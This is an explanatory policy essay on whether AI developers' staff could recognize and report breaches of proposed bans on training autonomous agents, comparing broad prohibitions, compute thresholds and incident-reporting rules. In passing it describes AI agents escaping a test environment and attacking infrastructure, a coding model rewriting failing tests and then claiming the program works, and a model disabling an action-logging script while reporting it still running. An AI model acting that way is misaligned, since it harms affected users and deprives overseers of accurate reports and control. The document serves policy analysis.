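# Tool training, agent training and whether AI developers' employees can recognize and report a violation

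## What a tool-only rule would ask employees to notice

A tool-only rule is a proposed AI regulation that would let companies build systems that help people with bounded tasks, but forbid them to build general systems that pursue goals on their own. Enforcement would depend partly on the people who do the training, because they would often be the only ones in a position to see a breach. For example, an engineer at an AI company might be training a coding model on programming problems, with a setting that caps each attempt at 50 actions, such as opening a file, editing a line or running a test. Too many attempts hit the cap before the code works, so the engineer raises it to 500 and starts a new run, changing nothing else. If a ban on training autonomous agents were in force, neither the engineer nor a colleague who saw the edit would be sure whether it broke the ban.

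### Tools, agents and training

A tool, as the term is used here, is an AI system that answers or carries out a bounded request and leaves the next step to a person. For example, a programmer asks for a function that sorts dates, gets it, and decides what to do with it. An agent chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Asked to stop a checkout page from crashing, it finds the relevant files, tries a change, reads the error message, and keeps trying changes until the page works or it gives up. Both tools and agents can engage in "tool use", which means calling outside software such as a search engine, a code runner or a browser. A chatbot does this when it looks up tomorrow's weather before answering, and so does an agent when it books a flight.

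Developers first train a model to predict text. Post-training is all the training after that, for instance on examples of clear and polite answers. It includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks, receives a score, and is adjusted to make higher scores more likely. For a coding model, the score might be the share of tests that its program passes. An episode is one attempt, from first prompt to score. The horizon of an episode or task is how many steps, or how much time, it takes, so the engineer has raised the maximum horizon tenfold. The unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10^25 FLOP to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

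These definitions do not settle the engineer's case. One could say that the model was already becoming an agent before anyone changed the setting, since fifty actions in a row with no person in between is a series of actions towards a goal. One could also say that it is still a coding tool at 500, since a person gives it each problem and decides what to do with the result.

### Who wants to restrict agents, and in what terms

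In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reviewed agent products and research and concluded that risks to people grow as users cede control. All four work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They describe five levels of autonomy and want developers to avoid systems "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". They prefer semi-autonomous systems over which people keep some control.

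| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | When the program takes one preset path or another | How each path works |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including which tool and which inputs | What functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to continue | What functions exist |
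| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including new code that it writes and runs | Nothing |

The engineer's model is hard to place on this scale. It decides after each action whether to go on, which makes it a multi-step agent. It also writes and runs code, which is how Mitchell and colleagues describe the top level. Only the phrase about "predefined constraints" excludes it from that level, and only if the code runs in a sealed test environment. Raising the cap from 50 to 500 does not change the model's level. The levels also describe the program around a model, and a company can put the same model into a product that stops for approval after every edit or into one that runs all night. The engineer may not know which product the training run will lead to.

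Other proposals base the prohibition on planning ability. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Science*, says that "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents. It argues that an agent that plans far ahead has an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control, given the opportunity, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent. On this argument, a regulator cannot wait to examine the finished system, so the rule has to prohibit building it. The offense would then take place during a training run, and the training staff would be the main witnesses.

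Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, recommends that companies build "Tool AI" instead. His essay *Keep The Future Human* (2025) proposes barring systems that combine high intelligence, high generality and high autonomy until someone can guarantee that they are secure. It describes autonomy as "independence of action". A model that is excellent at programming but useless at everything else might be allowed because it lacks generality, but to be sure, an employee would have to judge whether its intelligence, generality and autonomy each count as "high".

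Some researchers want to regulate agency more directly. *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) proposes the criterion in its title, and the engineer's edit is clearly relevant to it. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring how rigidly a system holds its preferences, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal, and setting limits that developers must not exceed. They say the method still needs testing.

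Some volunteer programmers already apply a small version of the tool-only rule. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of the AI policies of popular open-source projects, found projects that accept contributions written with AI help but refuse those from autonomous agents. The policy of Requests, a widely used Python library, reads "Absolutely no unsupervised agentic tools like OpenClaw". These policies cover the use of AI, but not its training, and they can change quickly. At least one project dropped its ban on AI-generated contributions and wrote guidance for coding agents instead.

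### No agreed definition of an agent

People who build and study agents disagree about what an agent is. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) trace the disagreement back to the 1970s, when computer scientists began to use the term, and find that it persists in companies' own documents. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The first definition emphasizes completing the task, and the second emphasizes the model's control over how the task is done. Lassiter and Bent add that a system that merely calls tools, a system that pursues a goal over many steps and a system that adapts over time may all be called agents. An employee who overhears that a team is "training an agent" therefore learns little about what kind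 of system it is.

Public bodies have not agreed on a definition of an agent either. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers and identified only one government framework written specifically for agentic AI, which Singapore released in January 2026. That framework says "There is no consensus on what defines an agent". *Mind The Gap* (2026), a comparison of official definitions, notes that the European Data Protection Supervisor reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems with several agents, while New Zealand's framework requires only one. A single model that works alone through 500 steps would therefore count as agentic AI under New Zealand's framework but not under the European Data Protection Supervisor's definition.

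A legislature could still write its own definition, as statutes often do for contested words. But the drafters would have to classify cases on which practitioners now disagree, and employees would read the definition with their own workplace's meaning of "agent" in mind.

### "Drive safely" and "50 km/h"

The drafters would also have to choose between a broad standard and a bright-line rule. A broad standard, such as "drive safely", is stated in terms of purpose, capability or risk, and someone must interpret it in each case. With a bright-line rule, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, a measurement or an observed event can settle whether someone has broken it, with little judgment. A passenger who thinks the driver is reckless has to argue about rain, traffic and skill, but one who sees 70 on the speedometer can tell that the driver is over the limit. However, a speed limit can miss dangerous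 driving, since a driver who goes through a school crossing in fog at 45 km/h has not broken it.

"Do not train general autonomous agents" is a broad standard, and the engineer and the colleague could argue at length about whether the change violates it. A rule that no training episode may exceed 200 actions (the number is only an illustration) would be a bright line. Anyone with access to the settings could see that the change to 500 breaks it. It would still be hard to determine whether anything dangerous begins just above 200 actions.

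### Why enforcement would lean on insiders

Outsiders can see much of the AI industry. Wasil and colleagues list ten ways to check compliance with an international agreement on AI, including satellite images, heat signatures, customs records and electricity monitoring. An observer who knows how much energy a data center consumes and how many operations its chips perform per unit of energy can multiply the two to estimate the FLOP.

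Establishing the purpose of the operations is much harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a "large leap" from finding a data center to determining how its owner uses it. It says power readings may help to separate the development of models from their everyday use, but are too coarse to enforce a ban on a specific type of development. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an observer would struggle to classify the work reliably even with substantial data on hardware use and nobody trying to hide it.

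The engineer's edit would have little effect on the company's electricity use. If the company ran a million episodes of 50 actions in one month and 100,000 episodes of 500 actions in the next, both months would contain 50 million actions. Power use would differ somewhat, because a model late in a long episode has more history to process at each step, but nobody outside the company could work out the cap from its electricity bill.

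Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe work through people: whistleblower programs, interviews of personnel and national intelligence. All three rely on the difficulty of keeping a large group quiet. The published credits list 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Different violations would have different witnesses. Builders, suppliers and finance clerks might know of a hidden data center, but a false account of what a known data center is doing would be visible mainly to the project's researchers and engineers and to the managers who ordered the deception.

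Such programs also need no new hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both whistleblower programs and staff interviews as highly feasible within a year. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), suggests that people who take part in secret violations may report them because they fear the result themselves. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies showed some sign of such worry in July 2026, when they publicly called for an international capacity to pace automated AI development (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026). However, senior figures at those companies signed too, and employees need less courage to sign alongside their superiors than to report them.

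Harack and colleagues think personnel-based checks are too unreliable to carry an agreement by themselves. Baker and colleagues warn that a determined violator could compartmentalize the work and pick loyal staff, and that automation may reduce the number of people who could talk. Nearly all of this literature is about treaties between states, and much of it deals with large, secret projects, where an insider mostly needs courage and access. An electrician who has wired an undeclared data center knows that the building exists and needs only to learn that nobody declared it. By contrast, everyone on the engineer's team can see the change from 50 to 500, but they have no way to tell whether it is a violation, and a safe channel to an inspector would not give them one.

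### The law today

No law in force forbids anyone to train an agent. The European Union's AI Act has no separate category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the legislature chose a technology-neutral definition of an "AI system," which covers agents, so that it would not have to revise the text with each new design. In the United States, Perez reports, state AI laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure. A June 2026 federal executive order on advanced AI expressly declines to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new models.

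Leading developers train agents openly. When some 1,200 OpenAI agents got out of a test environment in July 2026, and about 700 of them went on to compromise Hugging Face's infrastructure, OpenAI published a technical report. The escape and the intrusion caused the scandal, but building the agents was ordinary business. An engineer who changes 50 to 500 today breaks no ban on training agents, so a colleague has no such violation to report. Much of the evidence on how a future rule would work has to come from comparable rules in other fields.

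Some people want such a rule to broadly prohibit training autonomous agents. Others want it to set measurable limits, such as the training thresholds in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. A third group would focus on protecting and advising employees who are unsure, however the rule is worded. These groups disagree about whether staff can tell tool training from agent training, whether a vague rule keeps staff silent, whether any measurable quantity separates the two kinds of training, and whether a report based on a number is easier to believe.

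## The case for broad prohibitions

People who favor a broad prohibition want the law to name the kind of system or line of research they fear and to leave borderline cases to someone's judgment. A bill in the US Congress and a draft treaty show how such a law might read. The bill would ban systems that reach a certain level of ability, and the treaty would restrict research that would make AI more capable. Neither bans agents as such, but an employee who saw the cap go from 50 actions to 500 would have to interpret them much like a ban on agents.

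### A ban on a level of ability

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. They mainly argue that AI companies are losing control of their own products. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, they cite the July escape of OpenAI's agents, which the company took nearly two weeks to discover. They also cite past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their systems advanced beyond their safeguards, and say none of the three has done much to keep them. If developers cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, lawmakers can hardly list the dangerous designs in advance. A ban on superintelligence itself would cover designs nobody has thought of yet.

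*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. One is a system that matches or outperforms people across a "broad range" of domains or tasks, or that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such abilities. The other is a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing or undermining the US government. Without the clause on modification, a company could build nearly all of a prohibited system, leave one component switched off, and deny that it had built anything illegal.

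Sanders has described superintelligence as a mind "capable of operating independently beyond our control", according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. But the first definition does not require independence, so a system that only answered questions would be illegal if it answered well enough in enough fields.

The penalties apply to anyone who attempts to "violate or circumvent" the bans and pauses in the bill, so someone who obeyed the letter of the law while defeating its purpose could still be punished. A person could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could be forced to dissolve, a penalty known as the "corporate death penalty".

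The sponsors introduced the bill on September 23 and have published its text. Its definition of superintelligence may be narrower than the one in the summary. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, so one that only equaled people might be legal. Neither Stan's account of the definition nor the one in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) includes the words about easy modification. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction (*AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, Roll Call, 2026). It would pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more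 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and clear rules.

The bill had no number when the sponsors unveiled it, and Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The sponsors' summary mentions no reporting channel or protection for whistleblowers, and neither do Roll Call or Cappelletti. Several current employees of AI companies have still endorsed the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, so at least some of the people likely to witness a violation would want the law to work.

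### A ban on a line of research

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which put this version online to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Article IV limits the size of training runs. MIRI expects that developers would get around such limits in time by finding better algorithms, which yield more ability from the same amount of computing. *Article VIII* therefore restricts five categories of research:

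- improvements to the methods for creating frontier models (the most capable ones) that would raise their capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use
- training methods that spread the work over many sites or suit consumer hardware
- research into kinds of AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A Research Controls division, part of a new international agency, would classify each restricted activity as Controlled or Banned. Governments would monitor Controlled Research and open it to the division's review. Nobody could conduct, fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist Banned Research. The division would also answer questions about the boundaries, including from individual researchers, and could change the definitions as conditions changed.

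### Why leave the boundary open?

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a judge or official decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules take more work to write because someone has to study the cases in advance, but standards are harder to follow because people have to predict how the official will decide. Kaplow concluded that rules suit conduct that is frequent and similar, and standards suit conduct that is rare and varied. For example, if ten thousand factories discard the same solvent, a regulator should study it once and set a limit. If one laboratory makes an unusual compound once a year, it is enough to require the laboratory to dispose of it safely.

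AI training can be seen as either rare or frequent conduct. Few companies build the most capable models, and each generation differs from the last, which favors a standard. But staff at those companies change training settings every day, which favors a rule. On Kaplow's reasoning, a standard might suit the decision to build a new class of system but work poorly for those daily changes.

Supporters of broad prohibitions can reply that any precise rule would soon be out of date. The notes to *Article VIII* cite AlphaGo, a Go-playing system that was state of the art in 2016 and does not fit neatly into today's stages of training. A precise rule based on AlphaGo's methods would probably not have covered the chatbots that followed.

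Companies also adapt to rules. David Weisbach, in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), observed that tax rules often treat unusual transactions wrongly, which does little harm until advisers notice and those transactions become common. Similarly, an AI developer limited to 200 actions per episode could train a model on three linked episodes of 200 actions, with each later episode starting from the files and notes the previous one left. Each episode would comply with the limit, but the model would practice tasks 600 actions long. A ban on training autonomous agents would apply however the developer divided the training into episodes.

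The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a broad prohibition of this kind. It covers any toxic chemical unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The treaty also lists particular chemicals for inspectors to track. Novichok nerve agents were not listed in 2018, when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, but using them as weapons was already illegal. Member states added them the next year. This is good evidence that a purpose-based ban can cover what its drafters did not list. However, nerve agents have almost no innocent uses, while a coding model that can work through 500 actions has many.

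John Braithwaite argues in *Rules and Principles* (2002) that broad principles give more certainty than detailed rules when the conduct is complex, changes quickly and involves large economic interests, all of which is true of AI. Part of his evidence comes from nursing homes. Australian inspectors applying 31 broad standards, such as a homelike environment, agreed with one another more than American inspectors checking hundreds of specific rules. But the Australian inspectors were trained officials who discussed their judgments with colleagues, staff and residents, while an employee who suspects a manager of breaking the law may have nobody to talk to.

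### What insiders know about a project's purpose

Employees often know what a project is for, even when its settings do not show it. Suppose one team raises the step cap to 500 because its coding assistant keeps running out of steps on long test suites, and another does so because the company wants to sell a system that runs a client's software department overnight. The configuration files could be identical, but employees on each team would know their project's purpose from planning meetings. That knowledge can help them recognize a violation only if the law covers a project's purpose and not just the cap.

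The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also defines what it bans by purpose, and the Soviet Union hid its violation in a network of civilian institutes whose equipment could equally have made vaccines. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and explained what the work was for. By then the weapons program had run for well over a decade under the treaty and employed tens of thousands of people. Many of them must have understood its purpose and kept quiet, for reasons that better treaty wording would not have changed.

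A broad ban could also give worried employees a violation to report. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked in 2024 for a right to warn the public. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, and the risks these employees feared were not yet illegal. If a law forbade building a system that could overthrow a government, employees who feared that their company was building one could at least file a formal report.

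The physicist Max Tegmark would go further and put the burden of proof on companies. According to *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, a summary of his argument, a company would have to show that its system will not teach terrorists to make bioweapons, cannot overthrow the government and will not escape human control. Regulators would not need to define superintelligence. This would make an insider's task easier in one respect, because an employee who had seen a test go badly and then found it missing from the safety case could report the omission without deciding whether the system was dangerous.

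### The engineer's edit under each text

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a colleague who wanted to report the engineer would have to judge what the finished model will be able to do. Programming is only one domain, so a model that did nothing else would probably be legal. But developers usually build coding models on top of general ones, which can also draft contracts and discuss medical symptoms. The colleague would have to compare the model with people in each field and decide how many fields make a "broad range".

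The wording on easy modification makes the case harder still. If training with 500 actions would make the model illegal, then perhaps it was already illegal at 50, since someone could turn it into a forbidden system by changing one number. That change takes seconds, but the training run that follows may take weeks and thousands of chips, and the sponsors' summary does not make clear whether that counts as easy. Nobody on the team could tell from a configuration file whether the model could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity.

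The precursor characteristics are easier to observe. In the longer episodes, the colleague might notice the model rewriting a failing test so that it passes and then telling the user that the program works, which looks like deceiving humans. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. If so, the colleague could have made the same report about last year's model, and the new department would learn little about this run from it. The colleague could be surer about the pause. If the company had recorded 10^25 or more operations for the underlying model, further work on it would presumably be unlawful, whatever the cap.

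The treaty requires a different judgment. *Article II* defines the methods for creating frontier models to include reinforcement learning algorithms and other post-training, but to exclude anything that leaves a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. The colleague would know whether the engineer had made the model more persistent by further training, which could fall in the restricted category, or by rewriting its instructions, which would not.

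The colleague would then have to decide whether a higher cap improves a method or only uses it. The engineer raised the cap so that the model would solve more problems, which sounds like an improvement. But cleaning the training data or fixing a scoring bug would also be an improvement in that sense, and nearly everything a training team does would then be restricted research. In practice the answer would depend on whether the division had classed the work as Controlled or Banned. MIRI's *International Agreement* suggests that inspectors could check training against a list of approved methods, which staff could presumably consult too. If the list included "reinforcement learning on programming tasks" without specifying a length, the colleague would still have to decide whether the higher cap was an improvement.

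At that point the colleague could ask the division in writing. This is the best feature of *Article VIII* for employees, and the published descriptions of the Sanders–Casar bill include nothing like it. An answer would also help other teams because, as Kaplow pointed out, decisions under a standard become something like rules once officials follow them as precedents. But *Article VIII* sets no deadline for answers, and the run might end before one arrived. It also doesn't provide for confidential questions, and the colleague could lose their job for describing an employer's unreleased training methods to an outside body unless the law protected people who ask questions or mistakenly report a violation.

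### Who would decide what is banned?

Critics of *Article VIII* say that it sets up a division to decide which research counts as dangerous, and then bans whatever the division picks. The division would interpret the Controlled and Banned categories, sort research into them, and have the power to change what each one covers. Governments and companies would press it to permit more, and if it gave in, its definitions could still look respectable. An employee might report a project as Banned Research and learn months later that the division had moved it to Controlled.

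One of the drafters has conceded that they do not yet have good answers about the article's details. The texts would place some limits on the division by giving every member country a representative on it and requiring changes to the definitions to follow a set procedure. The *International Agreement* aims to keep the restrictions as narrow as possible and explicitly exempts specialized systems such as self-driving cars. It also estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research, so the division might be able to answer most of their questions.

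The drafters also have a precedent in American nuclear secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons counted as secret from the moment anyone thought of it. Congress loosened the system in 1954 so that private companies could build a civilian nuclear industry. This shows that a government can restrict a whole field of knowledge and later relax the restriction. Whether the restriction was constitutional is less clear. The courts could have decided in 1979, when the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case.

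A lawyer's essay, *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, uses nuclear policy to argue against outcome-based bans. It says nuclear treaties ban specific activities and materials, with thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, rather than "whatever weapons might end humanity". Resistbot's petition for the Sanders–Casar bill, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, offers a response that it credits to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Laws routinely regulate categories that need expert interpretation, he argues, and by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. Physicists also knew roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs before diplomats wrote the number into safeguards, but nobody has yet established a comparable figure for AI.

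## The case for measurable limits

Supporters of measurable limits want to write a number into the law even though they accept that nobody has found AI's equivalent of 8 kilograms of plutonium. They think a rough limit that people can check before a training run begins is more useful than an accurate description of danger that nobody can apply until the run is over. MIRI takes this approach in its draft treaty, which also restricts research. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, prefers observable events to quantities, and wants AI companies in California to report certain events whenever they happen, even if nobody can say how dangerous they were.

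### MIRI's computing limits

*Article IV* of the draft treaty sorts training runs by the number of operations they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight or approval |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance; the new international agency can refuse, monitor or pause the run |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Governments have these duties and must also stop anyone in their territory from exceeding the limits. An advance report must contain all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and the agency's staff must have supervised access to the data. If the agency does not answer within 30 days, the run may go ahead, but the agency can extend this deadline. Its Executive Council can make exceptions, such as for medical technology, by a two-thirds vote.

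The limits are low by current standards. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about a million dollars. It also estimates that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which were already behind the frontier, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using models that existed before the agreement, and developers could post-train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP.

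The engineer who raised the cap from 50 actions to 500 would be doing post-training. Suppose, for illustration, that each action takes 10^14 FLOP, counting both the model's attempt and the adjustment that follows. A million episodes of 50 actions would then take 5 × 10^21 FLOP and need no report. A million episodes of 500 actions would take 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which requires a report in advance, and more than two million such episodes would make the run illegal. A colleague could work this out from the settings without deciding whether the model was an agent. But the limits apply to total compute, not the length of an episode, so 100,000 episodes of 500 actions would again need no report.

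In the middle band, the advance report would give the colleague something else to check. The agency would approve a list of small changes that the developer could make during training, and would expect the developer to report each one. If the code in the report set the cap at 50 and the list did not mention the cap, changing it to 500 during training would depart from what the agency had approved. But the colleague would have to know what was in the report, and *Article IV* does not require anyone to show it to staff.

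### Why count operations?

MIRI would prefer to limit dangerous abilities directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be impossible to contain. They can estimate beforehand how many operations (FLOP) the training will take from the number of chips, their speed and how long they will run. A company might accidentally build a model with a forbidden ability, but it is unlikely to perform ten times as many operations as it planned. MIRI also set the reporting threshold high enough that hobbyists would not cross it through ordinary computing.

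Outsiders can also check a count of operations, at least for large runs, because inspectors can monitor the chips. Small runs are much harder to check. The draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster with the computing power of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip for AI, but MIRI admits that a cluster of that size "probably isn't reliably monitorable". MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, long enough that someone might notice. At that rate, they would reach the post-training limit in 73 days and the reporting threshold in about a week. The people running the chips may therefore be the only ones who know about a post-training violation.

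MIRI acknowledges weaknesses in its numbers. More computing generally produces a more capable model, but good data and algorithms can let a small training run produce a more capable model than a large one. Researchers know less about how computing used in post-training affects ability than about the effect of computing used in the first stage of training. Nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence, and MIRI calls its threshold a "gamble" that 10^24 is not enough. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard.

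The threshold would also allow more capable models over time. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, and says recent data suggest a much faster decline. It imagines the agreement taking effect in one to two years. By then, even at the slower rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 3 to 9 × 10^24 today, about the size of the two models it uses for comparison. The bright line in Article IV therefore depends partly on the broad standard in Article VIII.

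Counting FLOP is not always simple either. If a company gives the same model two rounds of post-training at 6 × 10^22 FLOP each, *Article IV* does not state whether they count as one illegal run or two legal ones. MIRI acknowledges that the rules for counting FLOP need more work. This problem is easier to fix than the vagueness of a word like "autonomous", because the agency could publish a formula for everyone to apply. Until it did, an employee could know every relevant number and still be unsure whether the company had broken the rule.

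### Events that companies would have to report

An observed event can settle a question as well as a number can, if the law describes the event clearly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives an example from the EU's AI Act where the description is unclear. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "serious incident", which includes "serious harm to property". But "property" seems to mean physical objects, so a model that breaks into a computer system may not have caused this kind of harm. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the EU's regulators, and LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. This is a guess, though, and OpenAI did report the Hugging Face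 breach under the same wording.

California's law has a similar problem. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, recognizes four kinds of incident:

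- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), changes them or copies them without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

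A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several dangers, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or help with making a biological weapon.

The first three categories apply only once harm has occurred. If a foreign government stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the company would often have no duty to report the theft. The last category requires no injury, but it is hard to apply. Suppose that during the longer episodes, the coding model switches off a script that records its actions and then writes that the recording is still running. To decide whether the company must report this, someone would have to judge whether it shows that a disaster with more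 than 50 victims has become materially more likely. LawAI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* calls this "a judgment a developer cannot make with confidence". The law gives no starting probability and does not define how large an increase is material, so two engineers could agree about everything in the logs and still disagree about whether the risk had materially increased.

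LawAI would make four kinds of event reportable as soon as they occur, whether or not anyone is harmed:

- unauthorized access to unreleased model weights, or changing or copying them without permission
- a model's circumvention of its developer's controls
- a cyberattack that a model carries out autonomously
- damage to critical infrastructure, or disruption of it

Companies would also have to report any death, serious injury or substantial property damage that a model materially contributed to through one of the listed dangers or through automated AI research. They would have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting them by failing to look for them.

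Under this list, the company would probably have to report the model that switched off the script, since it got around a control. Other cases would still need judgment. A coding model that rewrites a failing test so that it passes has arguably got around a control too, and this could happen thousands of times in one training run. Reporting every instance would give the state far more reports than it could read, but reporting only serious instances would make the rule vague again, because someone would have to decide what "serious" means. Copying weights to an outside server is a clearer case, because it leaves a record and needs little interpretation.

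Any list of incidents will miss some, so LawAI adds a catch-all. Developers would also report near misses and any other incident they believe bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. LawAI argues that this broad wording creates little uncertainty because it depends on the company's own belief, which the company already knows. However, people inside a company often disagree, and its managers have reasons to believe that an incident was minor. An outsider would find it hard to prove that the managers believed otherwise, unless an employee produced a memo in which they admitted it. LawAI would also let the Office of Emergency Services add new categories by regulation, so the list could later cover some of the incidents it had missed.

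LawAI is warier than MIRI of relying on FLOP. It expects models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations to soon surpass today's best, so it wants frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their general models, including those still in training. MIRI's threshold would restrict what a company may build, while SB 53 uses its threshold to determine which incidents a company must report. But both LawAI and MIRI expect better algorithms to make any fixed threshold out of date. To account for this, SB 53 has the state's Department of Technology recommend updates to its definitions every year. The department must aim for simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify, which are much the same qualities MIRI values in a FLOP limit.

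### What California has done

California has begun to act on incident reporting but has not yet changed the definition. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The agencies' recommendations include expanded reporting (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). On December 1, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, also wanted "full incident reporting".

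On December 7, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill, AB 1, that would cover the summer's loss-of-control incidents and shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours. Her summary of the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met SB 53's threshold. This is good evidence that the threshold is hard to apply, though it comes from a lawmaker who wants to replace it. The summary does not list the new reportable events, so it is not clear whether the bill follows LawAI's approach.

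### From companies to employees

MIRI and LawAI make these arguments about governments and companies. Neither *Article IV* nor MIRI's explanation of its thresholds nor LawAI's recommended amendments discuss reports by employees. The idea that employees would find it easier to report violations of such rules is an inference, not a conclusion that MIRI or LawAI draws.

California's law gives the inference some support, because its unclear wording also applies to employees. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that employees can report a developer that they believe has failed to disclose a critical safety incident. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* reproduces the definition of such incidents for employees, which repeats the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk". So an employee who finds the disabled script has to decide whether it meets that description, just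 as the company's lawyers do, but probably with less information and no legal training. If the law required companies to report any model that circumvents its controls, the employee would need to know only what the model did and whether the company had reported it.

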